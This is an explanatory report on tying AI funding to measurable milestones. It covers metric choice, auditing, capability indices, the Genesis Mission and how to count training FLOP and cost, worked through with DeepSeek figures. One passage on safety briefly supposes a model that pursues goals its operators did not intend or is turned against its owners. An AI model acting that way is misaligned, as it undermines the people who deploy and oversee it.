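# Measurable milestones for AI programmes: training cost, inference energy and defence capability

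## How milestone-based funding of AI works

Milestone-based funding pays for research and development in stages. A funder and a developer agree in advance on a series of results, and the funder releases part of the money each time the developer achieves one. The method is older than modern AI. NASA used it in the 2000s to pay for new cargo spacecraft, and universities often write it into the licences they grant to firms that develop university inventions.

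A milestone is a stated result, with a measure, a pass mark and a date, on which a decision or payment depends. Suppose a health ministry pays a firm to build a translation model. One milestone might be that by 1 June the model translates 90 per cent of a fixed set of patient leaflets without a serious error. The share of leaflets translated without a serious error is the metric, the quantity measured to decide whether the firm has met the milestone. The instalment the ministry then pays is a tranche. The ministry may also set a gate, a condition that must hold before it pays anything, however good the other results are. For example, it might require that patient records never leave its own computers.

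### Funder, developer and auditor

The funder knows what it wants the money to achieve, what the result is worth to it, and who will use the system and where. A defence ministry may also hold classified information about threats that it can share with few developers. The funder often knows much less about the technology. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that British defence build up the skills, vocabulary and testing capacity to act as an intelligent customer of AI.

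The developer knows the technology and also knows things about itself that it has reason to keep quiet. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers on how to pay for research, points out that innovators cannot credibly convey their abilities and costs, so a weak firm can pass for a strong one when it bids. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Once work begins, there is also a risk of moral hazard, because the funder may be unable to see how hard the firm is trying or what the work really costs, and the firm can coast. An AI developer has further private knowledge, such as how many training runs failed before the one it reports or how closely the test questions resembled the training data.

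An outside auditor's job is to narrow this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that published information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. It argues that publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material under controlled terms and publish conclusions others can rely on. The paper covers the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, but a claim about cost raises the same difficulty, because the developer holds the invoices and computer logs.

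The auditor starts with less knowledge than either of the other parties, but it can add a finding that the developer did not write, and sometimes a test that the developer has not seen. That finding is useful only if the auditor is independent, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

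In a typical cycle, the developer does the work and submits evidence, the auditor checks it against the agreed measure, and the funder reviews the gates and decides whether to release the tranche. If the developer misses the pass mark, the funder can withhold the money, allow more time or end the programme.

### Why a funder pays for results

Grants and research contracts are simpler than milestone payments. A grant usually provides money upfront or reimburses costs for work on a research question, while a research contract sets a timeline, a budget and a list of deliverables. In both cases, much of the money typically pays for attempts, and the funder bears most of the loss if an attempt fails. Milestone payments move part of that risk to the developer. According to Clancy and colleagues, this can strengthen the incentive to succeed and attract the developers with the best private reasons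 to expect success.

Their leading example is NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme. In the mid-2000s, NASA awarded Kistler Aerospace a contract to resupply the International Space Station, then withdrew it amid legal and procurement challenges. The programme replaced that contract with an open competition that paid companies fixed amounts for completing predefined development milestones. The money helped SpaceX, then a newcomer, build up its spacecraft business. The case is encouraging, but the effect of the milestones cannot be separated from the effect of opening the competition to new firms.

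A prize also pays only for success, but it pays at the end, so the developer has to finance years of work first. Private firms borrow at higher rates than governments do, so the wait makes the work more expensive and can shut out capable firms with little cash. Clancy and colleagues see a trade-off, because payment on results makes each participant try harder but may leave fewer participants, and the ones who drop out may have had the best ideas. Milestones reduce this problem by paying some of the money earlier. Passing a milestone also publicly shows progress, which can help a firm raise private capital.

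*Shirking, Sharing Risk, and Shelving* (Thursby, Thursby and Dechenaux, 2005) offers a related explanation. It uses a theoretical model of university licences to examine why these contracts so often contain more than fixed fees and royalties. It concludes that hidden effort, hidden quality and the wish to share risk all help explain why milestone payments are common.

In economic theory, however, paying for results is not always the best option. The working paper *Push or pull?* models a funder that can observe only some of what a researcher puts into a project. In this model, a grant rather than a prize can be the best choice because of how hidden ability and hidden effort interact, even though a grant gives the researcher little reason to supply effort that the funder cannot see. Matching grants, which require recipients to put in their own money, also help the funder to tell strong applicants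 from weak ones.

A funder can pay for a result only if it can describe the result well enough for someone to verify it. Clancy and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask whether they can articulate the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the most capable teams. Milestone payments require the first two. They look most attractive when the funder can't identify the best team, since a funder that can do so could also use ordinary procurement contracts and project grants. AI is one of the paper's examples of a problem whose solution is hard to specify. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose safety risks but be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like, or how to test for one. "Safe AI" would therefore be a poor milestone to base payment on, and a research grant or contract would suit the problem better.

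Precise wording protects the developer as well as the funder. If the target is vague, the funder can claim afterwards that the developer missed it and keep the money, and a court may struggle to decide otherwise. Developers who foresee this will invest less. Clancy and colleagues contrast the phrase "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is good enough for a grant, with a target both sides can check, a vaccine at least 75 per cent effective against two named groups of coronavirus.

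### Training, inference and FLOP

Training and inference account for most of the computing in AI. Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to produce an output, such as an answer to a question. Poleg notes in *The 50 Words That Explain AI* that pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes most of the arithmetic, and that developers then adjust the model using feedback on its answers. During inference, a language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of text about the size of a syllable. Training is therefore a large cost that comes before the model is used, while the cost of inference grows with every request.

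The amount of computing is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A training run takes a total number of FLOP. This unit is easy to confuse in print with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed as the number of operations it performs per second.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run an American national project could carry out. The core of their arithmetic connects the two units:

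FLOP in a run = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × running time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. It stays below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Berg and Ho assumed 40 per cent. They put the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar for 16-bit calculations.

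On those figures, a billion dollars' worth of H100s has a peak speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, or about 7.6 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent utilisation. The second figure is three to four times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If utilisation fell to 30 per cent, the same chips would perform only 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each FLOP would cost a third more. A funder that wants cheaper computing therefore has to ask both what the developer pays for its chips and how fully it uses them.

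### Metrics and goals

Funders value FLOP only as a means to some other goal. The health ministry in the translation example wants patients to understand their treatment, and any number in its contract is only a proxy for that goal. The gap between the number and the goal matters more once money depends on the number. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

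Metrics for AI programmes fall into four kinds, and the translation model could have a milestone of each.

- **Inputs** are what the developer puts into the work, such as the number of chips it has bought. An auditor can count chips and read invoices, but the chips may sit idle.
- **Efficiency** relates what the developer uses to what it gets, as in cost per FLOP or energy per inference. Cheap arithmetic can still go into a model that translates badly.
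- **Capability** is what the system can do in a test: here, the share of sample leaflets that it translates without a serious error. A good score leaves open whether any hospital will use the system, or whether real leaflets resemble the sample.
- **Outcomes** are the work that the system does in use, such as the number of patients who received a correct leaflet in their own language.

Outcomes are closest to the ministry's goal, but the developer does not control them. If the ministry paid only for outcomes, a developer with an excellent model would go unpaid when a hospital installed the system late or trained its staff poorly. Outcomes also take time to appear, which brings back the financing problem that milestones are supposed to ease. The developer does control inputs, and the auditor can confirm them within days, but they are weak evidence of whether patients are better off.

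### The UK's Sovereign AI procurement scheme

The British government already ties public money to AI challenges of this sort. In August 2026 it opened a research and development procurement scheme under Sovereign AI, a state-backed unit that invests in British AI companies. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the launch, and Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page now gives a larger budget of up to £180 million over the life of the scheme.

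The scheme offers companies contracts, rather than grants, to develop a technology for a stated public-sector problem and test it with the people who would use it. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) puts contracts at £250,000 to £10 million each, with most around £1–3 million. At least half of a contract's value must go directly on research and development, according to the competition guidance reported in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026). The technology should be past basic research but may still need testing before full deployment. Suppliers keep their intellectual property, and the government receives a licence to use the results for public purposes. Small firms short of cash can ask for some payment upfront, which addresses the same financing problem as staged payments do.

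The scheme opened with four challenges, covering productivity in the National Health Service, AI for defence, the efficiency of public computing infrastructure, and the safe adoption of AI agents, which are programs that carry out sequences of tasks with some autonomy. The government awarded the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, one of them intended to halve the cost of each unit of AI output (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). A second round opens on 7 December (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026).

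The challenges are broader than milestones. For example, the health challenge calls for "measurable system-wide efficiency gains", but the scheme's page gives no figure or date for them. Before a tranche of funding could depend on such a gain, someone would have to decide what to measure, how large the gain must be and when it must be achieved.

### The example programme

The example programme is an invented public programme whose managers have tried to make those decisions. No government runs it. It funds a developer to make AI cheaper to train and to run, and to build one defence system, and it releases a tranche for each milestone that the developer meets. The managers have drafted three:

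1. Halve training cost per FLOP in 24 months.
2. Cut energy per inference tenfold.
3. Deliver a validated drone-detection system for defending bases.

The first two draft milestones use efficiency metrics, and the last concerns a capability. Each has faults that will become clear when its terms are applied to real costs, measurements and tests.

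## Choosing metrics that track progress

The managers of the invented example programme drafted their milestones before they had asked whether the numbers in them were worth paying for. A funder can screen each candidate metric first, with five questions:

1. Does the metric follow the goal? The funder should imagine that the number improves and nothing else does, and ask whether it would still be glad to have paid.
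2. Does the developer's work move it? If the number improves across the whole industry anyway, the developer can earn the money by waiting.
3. Can an outsider check it? An auditor needs records, equipment or a test that it can examine without taking the developer's word.
4. How soon will it be out of date? A pass mark that looks ambitious on signing may be ordinary by the time the payment falls due.
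5. How cheaply can the developer raise it without real progress? The funder should look for the laziest way to hit the number and assume that somebody will find it.

If the answer to the first question is no, the funder can skip the others, because even a perfect audit can't make an irrelevant metric useful. A weak answer to one of the other questions is less serious, because the funder can shorten the deadline, pay for a better audit, or add a second metric that stops teams from meeting the first without making real progress.

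### Eight candidates

The table below applies the questions to eight metrics, some of them new here. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Fixed-quality cost is the cost of reaching a stated level of model performance, however many FLOP it takes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. The Remote Labor Index is the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes to a professional's standard. In an operational test, a system's intended users try it under realistic conditions, including against an adversary if the system would face one in use.

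The answers depend on the funder's goal, which is to get more useful AI for its money in the first seven rows and to protect a military base in the last. The growth rates for computing and for the ECI come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

| Metric | Follows the goal? | Does the developer move it? | Can an outsider check it? | How soon out of date? | Cheapest way to raise the result |
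|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly, since a large run can still produce a poor model | Yes, mainly by spending more | Yes, from computer logs | Within months: the largest runs grow fivefold a year | Run a bad design for longer |
| Chip count | Very weakly | Yes, by buying chips | Very easily | Within a year or two, as faster chips arrive | Buy old chips or leave them idle |
| Cost per FLOP | Partly: it covers the price of arithmetic, not its use | Partly, since chips get cheaper anyway | Yes, from invoices and logs | Within a year or two: chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year | Leave some costs out |
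| Fixed-quality cost | Closely, while that quality is still worth having | Yes, though published methods also lower it | With effort: the auditor must check both cost and quality | When the chosen quality becomes commonplace | Train for the quality test |
| Energy per task | Closely for running costs, if quality holds | Partly, since new chips also save energy | Yes, with a meter and an agreed list of equipment | Within a year or two | Switch to a weaker model |
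| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fairly well for broad ability, poorly for one use | Only if it trains its own model | Yes, for models open to testing | A fixed score ages by about 14 points a year | Train on material close to the benchmarks |
| Remote Labor Index | Well for remote freelance work | Yes, through the model or the software around it | Yes, with access to the projects and the judges | Quickly: the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | Spend far more computing on each project |
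| Operational defence test | Closely, if the conditions are realistic | Yes, although the operators' skill also counts | Yes, for observers with security clearance | When the adversary changes tactics | Choose easy targets and good weather |

No metric does well on every question. Chip count is the easiest to audit but the least informative. Fixed-quality cost and operational tests measure something close to what a funder wants, but they take much more work to check.

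Cost per FLOP and fixed-quality cost are easy to confuse. If a developer finds a training method that needs half as many FLOP to produce an equally good model, the fixed-quality cost halves but the cost per FLOP stays the same. A contract that rewards only reductions in cost per FLOP would pay nothing for the discovery.

The choice of metric also depends on whether the developer trains its own models. A laboratory that does can fairly take credit for a higher ECI score, but a small firm that builds a product on another company's model can't, because its score would rise whenever that company released a better one.

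### How the two capability indices work

A single benchmark cannot distinguish between models if they all score close to zero or all score close to 100 per cent. The ECI avoids this problem by linking 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many models have been run on several of these tests, and the overlaps let Epoch work out which tests are harder, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers.

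The underlying method is item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing. A standard model of this type looks like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. When C is far above D, it approaches 100 per cent, so a near-perfect result on an easy benchmark adds little information about a strong model. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

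The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A score therefore has no meaning alone, but Epoch's *FAQ* treats differences between models as meaningful and likens the index to an IQ test. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

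The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At that pace, a developer that starts at the frontier and sets a target of ten points a year would fall behind even if it met the target.

The index's scale could also change. Epoch re-estimates the index as results come in, and described keeping the two reference scores fixed only as a rough plan. Anthropic has its own version, which uses many private benchmarks and whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes by hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*. A milestone based on the ECI would have to name the publisher and the version, preferably with a saved copy of the data.

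The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

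A funder can explain 41 per cent to a minister as roughly two projects in five. But the figure depends on human judgement, so an auditor would have to examine how the evaluators reached their verdicts as well as what the agent produced. It also covers only work that a client can hand over as a self-contained project. For the health ministry, a test on its leaflets would still be better than either index.

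### How quickly capability targets expire

Epoch AI estimates that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, lasted about eight months. At launch, humans could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

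That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

If a contract had promised payment for "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3", the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra would have had a good claim to the money, but the funder could also have refused with good reason, because the model's scores with the adapted and standard setups are both genuine. An adapted setup can show what a model achieves with suitable support, while a standard one allows a fairer comparison between models. The contract has to specify which setup to use, along with the model's instructions and tools, the number of attempts and the computing it may use.

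Experts have a discouraging forecasting record, so it is risky to set a pass mark by asking them what will be ambitious in two years' time. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

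Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was still far too low. He predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September. A funder that had used his forecast as a pass mark would have thought it demanding but ended up paying for a result well below the frontier.

One way to avoid this is to set the pass mark relative to other models, for example within five ECI points of the best public model on the day of the test. Such a target does not become outdated in the same way, but it makes the developer's income depend on what its competitors release, and the developer may reasonably want a higher price for that risk. Shortening the time between setting the target and testing against it also helps, and is simpler.

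### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an American programme to speed up science with AI, and its targets vary widely in quality. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one platform. Around 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Unlike milestones, the targets do not release tranches of money, but the screening questions apply to them equally well.

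#### The 270-day deadline

The easiest target to check comes from the White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which gave the energy secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one national challenge. The order does not define "initial operating capability", but in military procurement, where the term is common, it usually means that the first users can put a system to its intended use.

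Three months into the programme, the department had not settled the format of the demonstration, though its director, Darío Gil, promised a "minimum viable product" that year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The demonstration on 22 July, 30 days before the deadline, was a pre-recorded video. It was played at a summit in Washington after several delays, and some of the audience felt let down. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a tour of general tools, including a single login for all partners and a gateway to commercial AI models. The department also announced 278 research awards, whose teams would gain access to the platform.

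The department met the deadline if showing the platform was enough. The stricter reading requires a working capability for a particular challenge, and there is little public evidence of one. The video came with promises of future access, and one laboratory director spoke of using the platform "as it emerges". In September the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page revised since the deadline, still described the platform as something the Mission "is building". That wording is only weak evidence against a working capability, because a platform can be in use while its builders extend it.

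In June, the department's nuclear security agency, NNSA (2026), announced a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, which it had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA said the vehicle was faster and cheaper to develop than usual. However, a successful vehicle does not show that the shared platform was operating.

The order's wording leaves little to enforce. The secretary had only to "seek to" demonstrate the capability, subject to available funds, so an honest attempt that failed would arguably have complied. The order also requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's operational status and measurable scientific advances, with the first due within a year. It does not require anyone to publish the report.

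#### Doubling research productivity

The Mission's best-known aim came from the department and is not in the order. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil described it in June 2026 as doubling the productivity and impact of America's trillion-dollar-a-year research and development within a decade. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. The difficulty is deciding which measure of productivity or impact should grow at that rate.

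Productivity is output divided by input. The input could be dollars or researchers' hours, but research has no agreed unit of output. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI can help people write more of both without any gain in knowledge. Impact is harder to measure, since the value of a discovery may take decades to appear. Even with a good measure, an auditor would struggle to separate the Mission's contribution from that of the commercial AI tools that scientists would have used anyway.

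At a House hearing in December 2025, the department was still identifying its measures of success, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Six months later, Nextgov described the possible measures as "myriad". Applicants for the Mission's money seem to face a stricter standard. *Genesis Foster* (2026), a slide deck on a training site run by Argonne National Laboratory, lists grand promises without quantitative baselines among the things that "won't win". The doubling aim would fail that standard because it has no quantitative baseline, though the slide is informal advice about the funding call rather than the department's own rule.

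When a goal has no measure, people tend to supply one, and speed is the obvious choice. In *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, Duraisamy (2026) observed that people who talk about doubling productivity usually mean speed. He argued that trust is the harder problem, because scientists have to establish how uncertain a model's results are and where they stop applying, and proper validation takes years. If a programme measured only speed, that work would count as a delay.

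#### The 26 challenges

In February 2026, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set out 26 challenges. Most describe a direction of work, but the nuclear energy challenge is one of the few with figures. It calls for schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50 per cent lower, but doesn't give the starting point for either. American reactors have varied greatly in how long they took to build, so "twice as fast" could be an achievement or very little, depending on which reactor the department uses for comparison.

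The Institute for Progress, a science and innovation policy think tank, criticised the list shortly before the department announced its awards. It noted that the order compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal rather than 26. It recommended that the department choose a few priorities, decide whether the challenges or the platform come first, and specify results that Congress can check. If the aim is cheaper electricity, for example, the department should say how much cheaper. The funding call had added to the confusion by listing 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

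The criticism is persuasive about money. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the Mission, and both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. A clear result would be easier to defend to Congress than a general promise. Cutting the list would be politically difficult, as IFP acknowledges, because some national laboratories would gain less than others and their representatives might object.

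Numerical targets can also lead a programme to favour work that is easy to count. According to IFP's summary, one nuclear challenge aims to cut planning and documentation time at hazardous sites by 50 per cent. An auditor could confirm that from dated records in an afternoon, but would need far longer to check whether the safety analyses were still sound, which matters more to the people who work there. Duraisamy reported a similar worry at the university summit, where participants felt that the challenges' concrete milestones and timelines did not suit problems that call for exploration.

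The same contrast appears throughout the Mission. Login records could show whether all 278 teams had access to the platform by a given date, but the department could truthfully report success even if no team had discovered anything. Doubling the productivity of American research would be worth far more, but nobody could say with confidence in 2035 whether it had happened. A funder would do better to pay for an intermediate result, such as a new material that a team predicts with the platform and an independent laboratory then makes and tests. This would be a small but real part of the goal, and an outsider could check it.

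### Cost, energy and defence metrics as signs of frontier progress

The example programme's three draft metrics also fall between what is easy to measure and what is important. Training cost per FLOP measures how much arithmetic a developer gets for its money. This has some bearing on frontier progress, because cheaper arithmetic makes larger training runs affordable. But those runs have grown mainly because developers have spent more, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. On Epoch's figures, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen by about half each year since 2023. Cost per FLOP also leaves out better training methods, which can improve a model without making any operation cheaper.

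Energy per inference is the electricity a model uses to produce an output. Reducing it can make a capable model practical for more people, which is valuable in itself. However, the figure can also fall because a smaller, weaker model has replaced the original. It could rise as capability improves, because a new frontier model may reason for longer and use more energy per answer.

Of the three milestones, only a validated defence capability involves testing what the system can do. A defence ministry needs to know whether a drone detector works in realistic trials, but a success shows little about the frontier of AI, since a modest model with good sensors might pass and the most advanced general model might fail.

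General capability means performance across many different tasks. Cost per FLOP doesn't measure performance on any task, energy per inference doesn't measure the quality of the output, and a drone-detection trial covers only one task. The ECI comes closer to measuring general capability, and a funder can use it as background when judging whether a target is still ambitious.

None of these numbers, including the ECI, measures safety. Safety depends on how a system behaves when it fails, when someone misuses it, or when it pursues something its operators did not intend, and the worst cases may be too rare to affect an average. A model could become cheaper to train, use less energy and detect more drones while also becoming easier to turn against its owners. A funder that cares about safety needs separate tests for it, and should require a system to pass them before the programme can proceed.

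## Measuring training cost per FLOP

Training cost per FLOP is the money a developer spends on training a model divided by the number of operations the chips perform. Under the first draft milestone of the invented example programme, the developer must halve this figure in 24 months, but the milestone doesn't specify which costs or operations to include. Those choices can halve or double the figure for the same training run.

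A single operation costs so little that prices are easier to quote per 10¹⁸ operations. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, can perform that many in about 17 minutes at full speed.

If the developer rents its chips by the hour, the sum becomes simple. The bill and the number of FLOP both grow with the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), so the chip-hours cancel out:

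cost per FLOP = price per chip-hour / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same relation to convert FLOP into dollars. It puts the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At $2 an hour, 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost $0.56 at full speed and about $1.70 at 33 per cent utilisation.

The second figure is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek paid, on its own assumptions, to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for the run, so outsiders can check both the cost and the amount of computation.

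### Counting operations from the model

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying and adding. When the model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, in what engineers call the backward pass, takes about 4 more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

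The rule counts only active parameters, which matters for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3 because it sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks. DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would make the FLOP count about 18 times too high, and the cost per FLOP too low by the same factor.

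The rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full computation at about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule. By the paper's count, the training run took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 per cent more than under the rule. Either count is valid, but a contract has to specify one and use it throughout.

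### Counting operations from the hardware

The other method, which Berg and Ho used, is to multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the running time and the utilisation.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Dividing the model-based count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this figure gives a utilisation of 33 per cent.

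That calculation also exposes a weakness of the hardware method. Chip-hours appear on an invoice, but developers usually calculate utilisation from a model-based count. Unless someone measures the work on the chips themselves, the hardware estimate therefore depends on the model-based count, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct.

Zhao and colleagues report higher utilisation for V3, 38.94 and 43.73 per cent, also against the 16-bit peak. Most of the gap between 33 and 39 per cent comes from counting attention, and the rest comes from counting only pretraining hours. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took about 2.66 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek spent the remainder on teaching the model to handle longer texts and on adjusting its answers. Using 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and only the pretraining hours gives 39 per cent. The 43.73 per cent figure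 also counts comparisons between each token and the tokens after it, which a language model doesn't use. Counting them would cut the reported cost per FLOP by 11 per cent.

#### Recomputed and discarded work

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again. DeepSeek did this in V3 for a few operations that take little compute. A developer that recomputed the entire forward pass would perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Counting the repeated operations would lower its reported cost per FLOP by a quarter, even though the model and the total bill would be the same.

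Training runs also go wrong. In its report on the larger V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) describes sudden jumps in the training error. It responded by returning to an earlier point in the run and temporarily switching to a procedure that made training about 20 per cent slower. The company paid for the steps it discarded, but a count based on V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would not include them.

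The model-based count is the better basis for a payment because repeated or pointless work cannot raise it. The hardware count is still a useful check. If the two counts differ by much more than recomputation would account for, the developer should have to explain why.

The European Union has had to settle similar questions, because its AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on hardware and the other on model architecture. Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to the news site PPC Land. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, points to the need for standardised methods, especially for complex designs.

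A 30 per cent margin may be good enough for deciding whether a model is very large, but it would be far too loose for the example programme. If the developer's first FLOP count were 30 per cent too low and its last 30 per cent too high, its cost per FLOP would appear to fall by 46 per cent, nearly the required halving, even if the real cost had not changed.

### Number formats

When a chip stores numbers in fewer bits, the numbers are less precise, but the chip can perform more operations per second. DeepSeek's V3 report states that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic theoretically doubles the speed. V3 did most of its heavy multiplication in 8 bits and kept the parts more sensitive to precision, including attention, in higher-precision formats.

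V3's utilisation is about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI estimated 23 per cent for the same run because it assumed a slower version of the H800, which plugs into a standard expansion slot. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek uses the faster version. Nobody seriously disputes what the chips did, yet figures for this run range from 17 to 44 per cent.

The choice of peak does not alter V3's cost per FLOP, since the bill and the number of operations stay the same. Comparing runs in different formats is harder for a funder, because an 8-bit operation costs less and is less precise than a 16-bit one. DeepSeek's V4 report deals with this by giving the compute needed to run the model in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which counts all operations as their 8-bit equivalents.

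Number formats are still getting smaller. V4 keeps most of its parameters in 4 bits. Current chips gain no peak speed from combining these with 8-bit numbers, though DeepSeek expects that future chips could be a third more efficient. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) uses 4-bit arithmetic for more of pretraining, including attention. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used 8-bit integers in pretraining a small model, and outsiders can replay every step. Strictly, integer operations are not floating-point operations, so a contract that mentions only FLOP could leave room for dispute over whether they count.

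### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The rule of six works best for pretraining, in which the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to the same question, a program or another model grades them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers also takes FLOP, in an amount that depends on their number and length.

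Epoch AI estimated the compute DeepSeek used to turn V3 into its reasoning model, R1. It assumed 8,000 rounds, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and about 4,000 tokens per answer, or roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in total. Epoch allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, four for generating the answer and four for training on it. This gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. But DeepSeek had not published the number of questions and answers for R1, so Epoch used figures from DeepSeek's earlier work. With 512 questions per round, the estimate would be half as large.

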